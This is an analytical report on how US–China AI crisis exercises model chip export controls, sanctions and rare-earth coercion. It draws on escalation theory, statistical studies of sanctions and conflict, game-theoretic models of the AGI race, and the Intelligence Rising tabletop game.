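# Export Controls, Sanctions and Economic Coercion in Simulated US–China AI Crises

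## The economic moves and how crisis exercises handle them

Since the late 2010s, researchers and think tanks have run exercises that simulate a crisis between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence. Players represent governments or companies and decide how to respond to a scenario. The two sides are usually competing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Players who want to hold the other side back without military force often use economic coercion, which means imposing or threatening economic harm to change another state's behaviour or limit what it can do. A US team may ban the sale of AI chips to China or sanction a Chinese AI company. A Chinese team may withhold rare earths, seventeen metals needed to make the strong magnets in drones, fighter jets and electric cars.

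When a US team in a crisis exercise cuts off China's chip supply, the move may replace force or make it more likely. The president may choose the ban instead of striking a Chinese data centre, but the ban may also convince Beijing that its position will only get worse and that it should act soon. To tell which, one has to know how the ban affects China and how quickly, how the exercise turns players' decisions into consequences, and what counts as escalation.

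### Where the leverage comes from

Training and running AI systems takes compute, the processing power that comes mostly from advanced chips. The supply chain for those chips has several choke points, steps controlled by so few suppliers that withholding the goods hurts the buyer. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them under contract. The market-research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at 69.9 percent in 2025, against 7.2 percent for Samsung in second place, according to the Taiwanese news service Focus Taiwan. Counterpoint Research, which counts the market a little differently, put TSMC's share at 73 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Both figures cover contract chips of every kind, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is higher still. TSMC in turn depends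 on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

Much of Washington's leverage therefore depends on other countries. *Balancing the Ledger*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study of chip controls up to late 2023, found that Dutch controls covered only a few products and that neither the Netherlands nor Japan named China as a country of concern. A US player who announces a chip ban assumes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan will go along, and often nobody in the exercise plays those governments. The ban would also come when the gap in AI compute is already wide. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that five US companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

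Beijing's leverage is at the other end of the supply chain, in raw materials. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), China supplied more than 90 percent of US demand for rare earths and more than half of US demand for each of twenty-four critical minerals. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Silverado Conducts Tabletop Exercise on Potential China-Taiwan Conflict* (2023) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's rare-earth refining at 90 percent and of its mining at 70 percent. The refining share matters more, because ore mined in Australia or California still has to be refined. Both sets of figures predate the export licensing requirements that Beijing imposed on several rare earths in April 2025, but a large fall since then is unlikely because new refineries take years to build.

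*Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, reviews twenty cases of US economic pressure and concludes that individual choke points matter less than the overall balance of economic leverage between the United States and China. An exercise that reduces the contest to one chip card and one minerals card leaves out most of that balance.

### Four moves and how they work

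An economic move can aim at denial, which keeps the target from gaining a capability, or at punishment, which inflicts economic harm. The targeted government can hope to end a punishment by making concessions, but these may do nothing to end a denial, because the other side objects to the capability itself.

Chip licensing is mainly a tool of denial. An export control forbids sending a listed good or technology to a country or firm without a government licence, and the US Commerce Department sets performance limits above which a chip needs one. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can also require a licence for the sale of a chip made abroad with US technology or software, or with equipment derived from them, even if the chip never enters the United States. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses some US equipment, so Washington can use the rule to forbid TSMC to make advanced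 chips for a Chinese customer.

A chip ban stops lawful new sales on the day it takes effect, but chips already in Chinese data centres keep working for years. The harm builds slowly, as rivals install newer chips and China falls behind. Smuggling slows it further, and CSIS reports that Chinese military and affiliated institutions were buying Nvidia's H100 chips in small batches from sellers inside China. A ban is formally easy to reverse, since officials need only approve licences, and one observer quoted by CSIS complained that Washington was granting them "like they're candy". Trust is harder to restore, and CSIS judged that Chinese buyers had changed their minds about the United States as a supplier and that the chip trade would probably not return to its earlier state.

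A ban on chipmaking equipment aims to keep China from making its own advanced chips. Here too, machines already installed keep running. After the controls of October 2022, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, warned that a shortage of key equipment might delay mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters. It still made a seven-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone, using an older generation of lithography machine. Chinese firms also bought heavily from Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in the months before those countries' controls took effect. These accounts all come from CSIS, and they suggest that an equipment ban takes effect over years and that the target can partly avoid it if warned.

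A servicing ban takes effect faster. Lithography and etching machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers, so withdrawing that support degrades tools China already owns, plausibly within months. The engineers could return as quickly as they left, but the subsidies Beijing pours into domestic replacements in the meantime would continue.

Players who call for "sanctions on an AI firm" do not always say which of two quite different measures they mean. The Commerce Department can put the firm on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it US-controlled goods. The firm can still bank, borrow and sell abroad, and the listing hurts it only as its stocks of those goods run down. Some firms avoid even that. A manager at an equipment maker told CSIS's source that certain Chinese customers changed their company names from one quarter to the next.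 The Treasury Department can instead block the firm, which hurts it immediately. Blocking freezes any of the firm's property within US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with it. Foreign banks also tend to drop a blocked firm, because dollar payments mostly clear through US banks.

Sanctions are also the hardest of these measures to reverse in practice. In a 2019 brief, CNAS counted 450 people and entities that the Treasury removed from its sanctions lists in 2014, 388 in 2017 and only 52 in 2018. Congress has limited how much relief a president can offer on his own, and banks stay wary of a firm or country after the sanctions end. An exercise that lets the US team lift sanctions within one turn gives it bargaining power that real presidents often lack.

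China's usual move is rare-earth licensing. Exporters apply to the Ministry of Commerce, which can approve, refuse or delay. The legal basis is China's Export Control Law of 2020, which authorises countermeasures against states that "abuse" export controls and claims authority over re-export through third countries. The Carnegie Endowment describes the system as modelled in many respects on the American one. Magnet buyers hold limited stocks, so a refusal can stop a production line long before a chip ban imposed on the same day visibly affects an AI laboratory. Refusals are also easy to reverse, because the ministry can resume approvals without an announcement.

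An earlier case shows the limits of this move. In 2023 Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two chipmaking metals that are not rare earths. Shipments fell sharply, buyers stockpiled, and some of the metal probably reached the United States through other countries. The Carnegie analysts think that each time China restricts mineral exports, it pushes customers to find other suppliers, so its leverage shrinks over time. Their argument is weakest for the materials that are hardest to replace, and they count rare earths among these.

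The US and Chinese moves thus take effect on different timescales. US controls mostly threaten what China will be able to do in several years, while Chinese controls can disrupt production this quarter and halt it the next. Many games nonetheless treat either move as one action that takes one turn.

### How an exercise turns a move into a result

Most AI crisis exercises are tabletop exercises, discussion-based games in which people play governments or firms and decide how to respond to a scenario. A facilitator runs the session. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places these games between decision games and full-scale wargames. Decision games last an hour or two, and participants say what they would do in response to a prompt. They usually involve no adjudication, the process of deciding by rule, dice or judgement what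 the players' moves lead to. Full-scale wargames run for days and can take a year to prepare. They often employ a white cell, a person or group whose only job is to rule on moves.

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, two teams play the United States and China and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among the AI advances on a "technology tree" and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and may keep a move secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, guided by scores for each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

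In this design, players have two actions a turn, so choosing a chip ban means giving up something else, perhaps a negotiation or a military deployment. This encourages players to treat economic pressure and force as alternatives. Because moves are simultaneous, China can respond to a ban only in the next turn, when its response is mixed in with its reactions to everything else. The facilitator also has to decide on the spot how far the ban slows Chinese research, which specialists with years of trade data still argue over.

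An exercise about sanctions may not include a team playing the target. In September 2023 Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington policy group, ran an exercise for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The scenario was set in 2028, with Chinese forces massing across from Taiwan. Committee members and senior executives discussed what economic leverage might deter an invasion and how China was likely to retaliate. Nothing in Silverado's account suggests that a team played Beijing. Without one, the side imposing the sanctions has to predict the retaliation itself. A China team can at least do something the US players did not foresee, though its members are still imagining how Beijing would act. Of the 43 *Intelligence Rising* games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, 21 took place in Britain, eight online and none in China.

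### Kahn's ladder

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Most discussions of it go back to the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, whose *On Escalation* (1965) arranged the possible stages of a superpower confrontation as a ladder of 44 rungs. In excerpts collected by the Hudson Institute, he calls escalation a "competition in risk-taking" in which either side could usually win by increasing its effort if the other did not match it.

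Economic measures appear at two distant points on Kahn's escalation ladder. Rung 2, "political, economic and diplomatic gestures", belongs to the stage before a proper crisis. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a hobbyists' copy of the text, describes these gestures as legal but unfriendly acts that punish, apply pressure or convey a message. Rung 20 is a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade, which Kahn calls an extreme form of nonviolent coercion and ranks above all earlier rungs "because of its continuing nature". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) lists the rungs in the same order. The embargo comes after large conventional war (rung 12) and nuclear ultimatums (rung 16) and is the last rung below the threshold Kahn labels "no nuclear use", so he did not regard economic measures as mild by nature.

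A chip ban falls between a gesture and a worldwide embargo, where Kahn's 44-rung escalation ladder offers little. CNAS complained in 2019 that only two of the rungs were economic. That count is slightly unfair, because Rung 7, "legal" harassment, covers hostile acts against an opponent's prestige, property or people within the limits of international law, and sanctions on a company fit that description well. Rung 7 sits between significant mobilization and harassing acts of violence.

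Defense One's *Add Economic Policy to Deterrence Planning* (2019), an article that grew out of CNAS's work, proposes a shorter ladder that ranks economic and military acts together by their expected effects:

| Step | Economic measures | Military measures on the same step |
|---|---|---|
| 3, harassing | Targeted sanctions on officials or institutions; trade restrictions that disrupt technology supply chains | Show of force |
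| 4, damaging | Limits on trade in sophisticated technology | Arming rebels; jamming satellites |
| 5, highly damaging | Sanctions that restrict money flows between the target and other countries | Sustained air strikes |
| 6, devastating | Comprehensive embargo and blockade | Large-scale conventional attack |

On this ladder a chip ban ranks level with arming a rebellion, while on Kahn's it might be rung 2 or rung 7, well short of any shooting. Whether a team "escalated" therefore depends partly on which ladder the observer uses. The 2019 proposal acknowledges that effects vary with circumstances and that a lattice or grid would work better. The problem is worse in AI crises because the harm from a chip ban depends on what the target believes about AGI. A government that expects AGI to settle the balance of power may see the loss of its chips as close to defeat, while one that thinks of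 AI as one industry among many will see an expensive trade dispute.

A crisis can widen in scope without becoming more intense. If Beijing answers a chip ban by requiring licences for mineral exports, neither side has moved closer to armed conflict, but the dispute now affects carmakers and arms manufacturers that had no part in it. Kahn also warned against reading the ladder as a prediction. He wrote that it shows many paths from a low-level crisis to all-out war, none of them "necessarily or inexorably" to be followed. De-escalating is harder than escalating because one side can start a dispute alone, but an agreement usually takes both.

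### Three readings and three checks

An economic move in an exercise can substitute for force, when players have a military option and feel pressure to act but choose a ban instead. It can be a step toward force, because the target retaliates or because the ban fails and the players who imposed it want something stronger. It can also accompany force without causing it. If a US team orders a chip ban and a naval deployment in the same turn, after China has blockaded Taiwan, the ban may have had no influence on the deployment.

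More than one of these readings can apply to the same ban. A US team may choose it as a substitute for force while the Chinese team sees it as a step toward force. Timing can also change which reading fits. If the US players believe that China will reach AGI within the year, a control that takes several years to work cannot prevent that, and a ban meant as a substitute may only postpone the argument about force until the next turn.

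Three checks help to sort these cases, and later sections apply them to each exercise as far as its records allow. The first is what the players said the move was for. A list of actions doesn't show whether a move was meant to deny, punish, signal or buy time. That takes notes or transcripts, which are scarce. For *Intelligence Rising*, facilitators filled in a documentation form after 17 of the 43 games, and much of what outsiders can learn about the other 26 comes from the memories of three people.

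Another check is what happened next. A strike two turns after a chip ban is weak evidence for the step reading when players move simultaneously and several crises run at once, because the strike may have had another cause. The evidence is stronger if the Chinese players named the ban as their reason, or if games that differed only in the ban ended differently. A game played once can provide only the players' own account.

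The last thing to check is whether the players or the facilitator linked the economic move to the use of force. The Chinese team might decide, unprompted, to blockade Taiwan because it has lost access to chips. In other cases the facilitator opens the next turn with news of Chinese warships at sea, or rules that a cyberattack has killed people. An escalation introduced this way shows what the designer thinks is plausible, which may be well informed but isn't an observation of how people in the role behave. In the game described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and then wrote up its lessons. They say that in doing so they pushed its stories in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly".

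## Why economic pressure might replace force or bring it on

The dispute over whether economic pressure prevents wars or starts them is much older than chip controls. After the First World War, Woodrow Wilson called sanctions a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" that would leave no need for force. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, four months after the United States cut off its oil. A player in an AI crisis who bans chip sales instead of bombing a data centre is assuming, as Wilson did, that economic pressure can replace force. Political scientists have spent decades studying when it does.

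### The case for substitution

The usual starting point is *Economic Statecraft* (1985) by the American political scientist David Baldwin. He argued that a government has to weigh a policy against the other policies open to it, so a sanction that will probably fail can still be the best choice if the alternative is a war that would probably succeed but kill thousands of people. Baldwin was responding to critics who had found that sanctions often don't work and concluded that governments impose them mainly for show. In *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, a dissertation on sanctions and armed force, Venteicher (2009) infers from Baldwin's argument that policymakers choose sanctions less because they expect them to work than because the losses from force are so much greater.

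In an AI crisis, this reasoning supports replacing a strike with a chip ban only if the ban hurts China, or holds it back, without bloodshed. Chip controls clearly meet that condition. Broad embargoes can do great harm to civilians, as the sanctions on Iraq did in the 1990s. The absence of deaths also makes a settlement easier, because a government whose citizens have died in an attack faces demands for revenge that lost chip orders don't create.

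The sender also has to be able to reverse the measure. A strike on a data centre can't be undone, so it gives little leverage once it has happened, whereas a licensing ban can be used in bargaining for as long as it lasts. But economic measures are harder to bargain with than this suggests, partly because lost buyers may stay away and financial sanctions are hard to lift. In addition, a US team that fears a Chinese AGI would lift its ban only if China ended its programme, which Beijing is unlikely to accept.

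Finally, the ban can replace force only if it leaves time to bargain. Sanctions work slowly, which helps in an ordinary dispute because each side learns how much the other cares before anyone uses force. In a race for AGI, the side that is falling behind believes it doesn't have that time.

There is decent evidence that economic pressure can get results at the stage of threats. Venteicher cites figures by the political scientist Daniel Drezner on US sanction threats between 1975 and 1994. The threat alone worked in 56 percent of trade disputes, 58 percent of disputes over labour standards and 92 percent of those over environmental rules. But Washington wasn't going to war over any of these, so the figures show that a threat can win a concession without showing that it replaced a war. They also suggest a problem for bans that do take effect, which tend to fall on determined targets because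 those that care less have already given in to the threat.

### The case for a step

Dale Copeland, another American political scientist, looks at the target's calculation. His trade expectations theory, set out at length in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), holds that a state that depends on imports gains from trade but is also exposed to losing it, and that the risk of war depends on which of these its leaders expect in the coming years. If they expect trade to continue, they value peace more than a war that would interrupt it. If they expect a rival to cut them off, they value peace less and foresee their own decline. While their forces are still as strong as before, a preventive attack, made because the attacker expects to be weaker later, starts to look sensible.

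This debate often returns to Japan in 1941. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina, from which it could threaten British Malaya and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets, so Japan needed permission to pay for anything it bought in the United States. The British and Dutch governments followed. Within weeks, American oil stopped reaching Japan. Its stocks would last perhaps two years, less in wartime, and every month of waiting left the navy with less fuel. In early September the leadership resolved to decide on war if diplomacy had produced nothing by early October.

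Historians disagree about how much of this the embargo caused. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference approved the move south and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. On 21 July Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval general staff, told his colleagues that Japan had some chance of beating the United States now but that the chance would shrink with time. American shipbuilding gave him good reason to think so. On one reading, Japan's leaders already believed they were running out of time to fight, and the embargo left them even less. It is also unclear whether any bargain over oil was possible, since Washington wanted Japanese troops out of China and Tokyo would not agree.

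Historians also disagree about what Roosevelt intended. Jonathan Utley has argued that the president meant to go on selling Japan some oil, and that officials around Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, made the freeze total by refusing to release Japanese funds. Waldo Heinrichs thinks Roosevelt cut off the oil deliberately, to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June. If Utley is right, the officials who ran the freeze turned what the president meant as a limited substitute for war into a step toward war. An exercise in which a US team announces a ban and the facilitator rules on its effect leaves out the possibility that officials will change a policy as they carry it out.

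A chip ban resembles the oil embargo on Japan in that the target has a stock to use for a while and can see its decline coming. The resemblance is imperfect, because oil stocks run out, while installed chips keep working and lose only their relative value. It is also less obvious what China would gain by fighting. Japan went to war partly to seize oilfields. Chinese players in some AI-race games go after Taiwan's chip plants, but these would be much harder than oilfields to keep running without foreign suppliers.

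Cutting trade can also raise the risk of war by leaving both sides with less to lose. In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) apply a quantitative model of trade, diplomacy and war to Russia and Ukraine. They conclude that Ukraine's shift away from Russian trade after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 made a war less damaging to its economy and, partly for that reason, more likely. Their estimate comes from a model fitted to a war scenario, so it can't show that more trade would have kept the peace in 2022. The mechanism does apply to chips, because Chinese dependence on TSMC gives Beijing a reason to leave Taiwan's plants alone, and a complete ban removes much of that reason.

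The sender may also be the one that escalates. Alexander George, who studied coercive diplomacy, described a "gradual turning of the screw", in which a government starts with the mildest form of pressure and adds to it until the target gives way. Venteicher cites the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 as the clear example. The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq almost as soon as it invaded Kuwait, the United States sent troops to Saudi Arabia, and war followed within six months. Twelve years later, the belief that sanctions had failed was a main part of the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. In both cases the senders escalated because they had run out of milder options, or thought they had, and not because Iraq attacked to escape the sanctions.

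### A worked example

A small example shows how export controls can either prevent a war or cause one. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. Either state may start a war in either period. War costs each side *c* whenever they fight it, and the winner holds the prize from then on. The target of the controls would win a war in the first period with probability 0.7. If they are still at peace in the second period, the rival offers the target just enough to avert war.

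Fighting now gives the target a 0.7 chance of holding the prize for both periods, which is worth 0.7 × 2 − *c*, or 1.4 − *c*. Suppose controls will cut the target's chance of winning to 0.3 by the second period. A war then would be worth 0.3 − *c* to the target, so the rival would need to offer only that much to avoid one. Even if the rival hands over the whole prize in the first period, waiting brings the target at most 1 + 0.3 − *c*, or 1.3 − *c*, so the target does better by fighting now. If the controls will cut its chance only to 0.5, waiting can be worth as much as 1.5 − *c*, and a peaceful bargain exists. No such bargain exists if the controls will cut its chance below 0.4.

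The rival would promise the target a bigger share in the second period to avoid a war in the first, but nothing would hold it to that promise once the target was weak. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is why a state in decline can't simply trade its present strength for future concessions.

The cost of war cancels out of these comparisons because the rival lowers its second-period offer by the same amount. This stops being true when war is very costly. In the case where the odds fall to 0.3, a war cost above 0.3 means that the rival need offer nothing later, so waiting is worth at most 1. Once *c* passes 0.4, fighting is worth less than that. A nuclear war would cost far more than 0.4 of almost any prize. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that AGI will not change this.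 He expects that even a state with an enormous AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

If Fearon is right, a chip ban is unlikely to bring on a deliberate all-out war, so the step argument has to be about smaller uses of force, such as sabotage or a strike on a data centre, that the attacker hopes will stay limited. The example measures *c* relative to the value of the prize, so the same war has a lower *c* for a government that values AGI more.

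The calculation also makes moderate controls look better than they are. In the case where the odds fall to 0.5, the target keeps the peace only if it gets at least 0.9 of the prize in the first period. If it gets half, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.5 − *c*, or 1 − *c*, and it fights. The rival therefore has to make large concessions in the first period to keep the peace, which leaves it with 0.6 + *c* over the two periods, exactly what it would have had without any controls. Washington is not going to give Beijing most of what it wants on other issues just after banning chip sales. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, does list rewards and reassurance, such as transparency or sharing technology, among the ways to avert an attack on a country's AGI programme. In the example, whether moderate controls lead to war depends on such measures.

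The target's starting odds also matter. A target with an even chance or worse would never fight if the rival gave it the whole prize in the first period, but the rival won't do that, so even a weak target may fight. For example, if a target has odds of 0.4 now and 0.1 later, a war cost of 0.1, and half the prize in hand, fighting is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.5. Japan's leaders were roughly in this position in 1941, when few of them thought their chances were good.

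Suppose instead that the United States is losing ground, and that its odds of winning a war are 0.7 today but will fall to 0.3 if China pulls ahead in AI. Striking now is worth 1.4 − *c* and waiting is worth at most 1.3 − *c*, so the United States has a reason for a preventive attack. If export controls slow China enough to keep the American odds at 0.5, waiting can be worth 1.5 − *c* and that reason disappears. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) makes this argument, treating sanctions as a tool of military containment that can smooth out a shift in power that would otherwise lead one side to attack.

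The controls have to be strong enough without being too harsh. If they keep the American odds at only 0.35, waiting is worth at most 1.35 − *c* and the United States still strikes. According to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's short summary of McCormack and Pascoe's article, very severe sanctions can push the target to arm quickly or to attack before the sanctions take hold, and only moderate sanctions reduce the chance of war.

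Their example of sanctions that got this balance right is American pressure on Iran during the Iran–Iraq war. Peace Science Digest reports that Iran, which had relied on Western arms and spare parts, finished the war with 12 working helicopters out of 500 and received only 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered. Eight years of fighting Iraq also contributed to those numbers. The United States and Iran did fight briefly in April 1988, when the US Navy sank Iranian ships in the Gulf. The sanctions may have kept that clash small, but the case is messy evidence for the claim.

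The same controls can calm the government that imposes them and alarm the one they target if the two disagree about their odds of winning. If they agree, only one of them can be losing ground at a time, so controls can at worst shift the motive for a preventive attack from one capital to the other. But Washington may believe that its odds are 0.7 and that controls will limit their fall to 0.5, while Beijing believes that its own odds are 0.7 and that the same controls will cut them to 0.3. They can't both be right, since their chances of winning would add up to 1.4, but such disagreement is likely in a race towards a technology that nobody has built. Washington then puts off its strike just as Beijing finds a reason to launch one. Relatedly, Mueller warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could motivate preventive action even if the breakthrough is a technical fantasy.

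Export controls may cut China's odds by less than either government expects. The nearest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on what CoCom implies for controls on China, cites a 1978 estimate by the Defense Department official in charge of export controls that they contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Soviet Union still got much of what it wanted through smuggling, espionage and third countries. It lagged mostly because its economy made poor use of the technology it obtained, a handicap that China doesn't share. Even so, governments decide how to respond before they know how well controls work, when the press is describing a "lethal blow", as it did when the first Trump administration cut off Huawei,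 which has since recovered.

CoCom also counts against a simple version of the step argument. It denied technology to the Soviet Union for four decades, and the Soviets and the United States never went to war with each other. However, it was slow, leaky and familiar, and neither side thought a single invention would decide everything.

### The statistics on sanctions and military conflict

The larger statistical studies find that military clashes are more common after sanctions, which suggests that economic pressure does not mostly replace force. Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, studied sanctions from 1948 to 1998 and found a significantly higher probability of military force after a sanction, especially when the sender was a democracy. They argue that voters and businesses push elected leaders toward sanctions that cost the sender little, which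 the target may read as a sign of weak resolve, so it holds out. But the leader has taken a public stand and would lose political support by backing down, and so escalates further than anyone planned.

Peterson and Drury (2011), in *Sanctioning Violence*, studied pairs of states from 1914 to 2000 and also found that a country under sanctions was more likely to face a military dispute started by a state that had no part in the sanctions, particularly when the sanctioning state was a large democracy. They think sanctions make other states less reluctant to use violence against the target. This seems unlikely to apply to China, which few third countries would dare to attack.

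These studies use data on militarized interstate disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to actual fighting. A warship sailing close to a coast can count. The results are therefore evidence of a higher risk of military confrontation, but much weaker evidence about war.

Venteicher gives the most usable numbers. He took 639 sanctions from 1971 to 2000 and counted how many preceded, within a year, a military dispute that the sender started with the same target. The answer was 183, or 29 percent. For pairs of states with no sanction between them the figure was about 1 percent. The pattern changed after the Cold War, when governments began to use sanctions far more often:

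| | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 198 | 441 |
| Share with a military dispute afterwards | 47.0% | 21.1% |
| Military disputes | 598 | 317 |
| Share with a sanction beforehand | 10.0% | 40.1% |

In the later period, a large share of military disputes began with a sanction, though most sanctions did not lead to a military dispute. Venteicher concludes that governments had come to use economic pressure as a regular step before using force.

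The gap between 29 percent and 1 percent can't be attributed to sanctions alone, because governments impose them in quarrels that are already going badly, while the comparison group consists largely of countries that had no quarrel at all, such as Portugal and Peru. Once Venteicher controls for trade, relative power, alliances, distance and democracy, the effect becomes much smaller. For 1990–2000 his coefficient for sanctions is 0.262. Read as a logit coefficient, this means that a sanction raised the odds of a dispute by about 30 percent, which would turn a 1 percent risk into a 1.3 percent risk. The coefficient is only twice its standard error, so the true effect could be close to zero. The estimates for sanctions by the United States alone are far larger, with the odds of a dispute 3.8 times as high in the earlier period and 2.8 times as high in the later one.

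His further claim that the link between sanctions and force grew stronger after the Cold War is doubtful. In the model just described, the coefficient fell from 0.325 to 0.262 and became statistically significant only because the later estimate is more precise. The American coefficient fell too. A second type of model shows an increase, but in that model the effect also varies with time, which makes the two periods hard to compare.

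Controlling for trade and distance doesn't remove the selection problem, because the most important factor, how seriously the two governments take the dispute, is hard to measure. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, argues that senders and targets both act on how much future conflict they expect, and that senders who expect a lot of it are readier to use sanctions. Sanctions are then partly a sign that the sender already expects conflict. Fighting also brings on sanctions, as it did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so causation runs both ways. Di Lonardo and Tyson, in *Deterrence and Preventive Sanctions*, call the selection problems in this field an insurmountable challenge.

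Venteicher's theory is one of selection, in which senders that care more about an issue go further, first to sanctions and then to force. Among the sanctions that began with a threat, weakly committed senders never went on to a military dispute, while moderately committed ones did so 27 times and strongly committed ones 46 times. If selection fully explains this pattern, sanctions don't cause the use of force, and the two occur together because both come from the sender's determination. In an AI crisis, a US team worried enough to cut off China's chips would then also be the team most likely to order a strike, whatever effect the ban itself has.

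Selection can also hide successes. If governments used sanctions only in disputes with a 60 percent chance of turning violent, and the sanctions halved that chance, the data would show violence after 30 percent of sanctions and almost none elsewhere. Sanctions would look dangerous even though they had prevented half of the clashes. McCormack and Pascoe argue more generally that a sanction's outcome has to be compared with what would have happened without it, not with the situation beforehand. Not every study finds a positive link between sanctions and conflict. Morgan and Schwebach reported in 1997 that sanctions were associated with slightly less conflict, though the result could easily have been due to chance, and that the balance of military power mattered more.

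The record is therefore weak support for the step argument, and even that support can't be confidently applied to a chip ban. Hardly any of the disputes in these datasets involved two nuclear powers, and many were about trade terms or human rights. The datasets also have no category for measures meant to stop a rival from inventing something.

### RAND's models of the AGI race

Because AGI has no track record to study, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, have turned to game theory. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives a payoff *B* from adopting the technology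 afterwards. Accelerating affects a country's chance of being first but makes a more dangerous AGI more likely.

When the gain from being first exceeds the perceived risks, both countries tend to accelerate, even where both would be better off slowing down together, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When the perceived risks exceed the gain, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues present this as a way to tell which dangers come from the technology and which from a failure to coordinate.

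The model does not include economic denial as a choice. Each country sets its own pace and cannot slow the other, and export controls come up only as background, in a passage on how governments have tried to shape the race. One could add a chip ban by lowering the target's chance of being first. The effect would then depend on how much the target could still gain by speeding up. If a little more haste would make up for the lost chips, the ban gives the target a stronger reason to cut corners on safety, but if no amount of haste would, it might as well slow down. The model also gives both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, so it leaves out the disagreement about the odds that made controls dangerous in the worked example.

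*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but here the countries can harm each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, yet the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each side does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if it sabotages. So both sabotage, and each gets 2.

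Root then adds complications: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each intensifies the competition and makes the situation less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, because in the textbook prisoner's dilemma repetition makes cooperation possible by letting each side punish the other later for cheating now. But in a race that one side might win outright, the winner may have no reason to fear punishment.

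It is unclear whether this mutual sabotage includes economic denial. RAND's summary of the paper does not define sabotage or mention export controls or sanctions. The payoffs would fit a trade war reasonably well, with the United States withholding chips, China withholding rare earths and both growing more slowly, but they would fit reciprocal cyberattacks on data centres equally well. If sabotage means withholding goods, the model describes two countries that damage each other economically and may never get to the preemptive strike. If it means cyberattacks, there is no economic stage and the conflict starts with a kind of force. A model that doesn't separate the two can't show whether a chip ban makes a strike more or less likely.

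The last version of the model includes dangers that grow for both sides as the race goes on, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to other actors. Root finds that these dangers could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Washington and Beijing could then apply export controls together against third parties, as the nuclear powers have done with bomb-making materials.

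## Chip bans in AI-race games with a live China team

In a game with people on both sides, the US team can cut off China's chips without attacking anything, and the people playing China can respond in any way they think of, whereas RAND's models fix each country's options in advance. Most of the evidence comes from *Intelligence Rising*, the game with two government teams, two company teams and a technology tree. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024, and a reporter has described a session in Paris in some detail. The AI Futures Project's exercises start much closer to the arrival of superhuman AI, when a new chip ban has little time to work.

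### Chip shortages in the 43 games

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a session of *Intelligence Rising* takes four to five hours. The company teams play AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu, so normally nobody plays Nvidia, which would lose sales if the US team banned chip exports, or TSMC, which would lose customers. A real president considering a ban would hear from both. In the game, a ban uses one of the US team's two actions for the turn, and the facilitator decides any further penalty.

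The game scores global stability as well as each team's soft, hard and cyber power. Stability typically starts at 7 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that disruptions to the chip supply lowered stability and slowed AI progress but did not stop it. Progress would be expected to slow rather than stop if teams can keep using the chips they already have.

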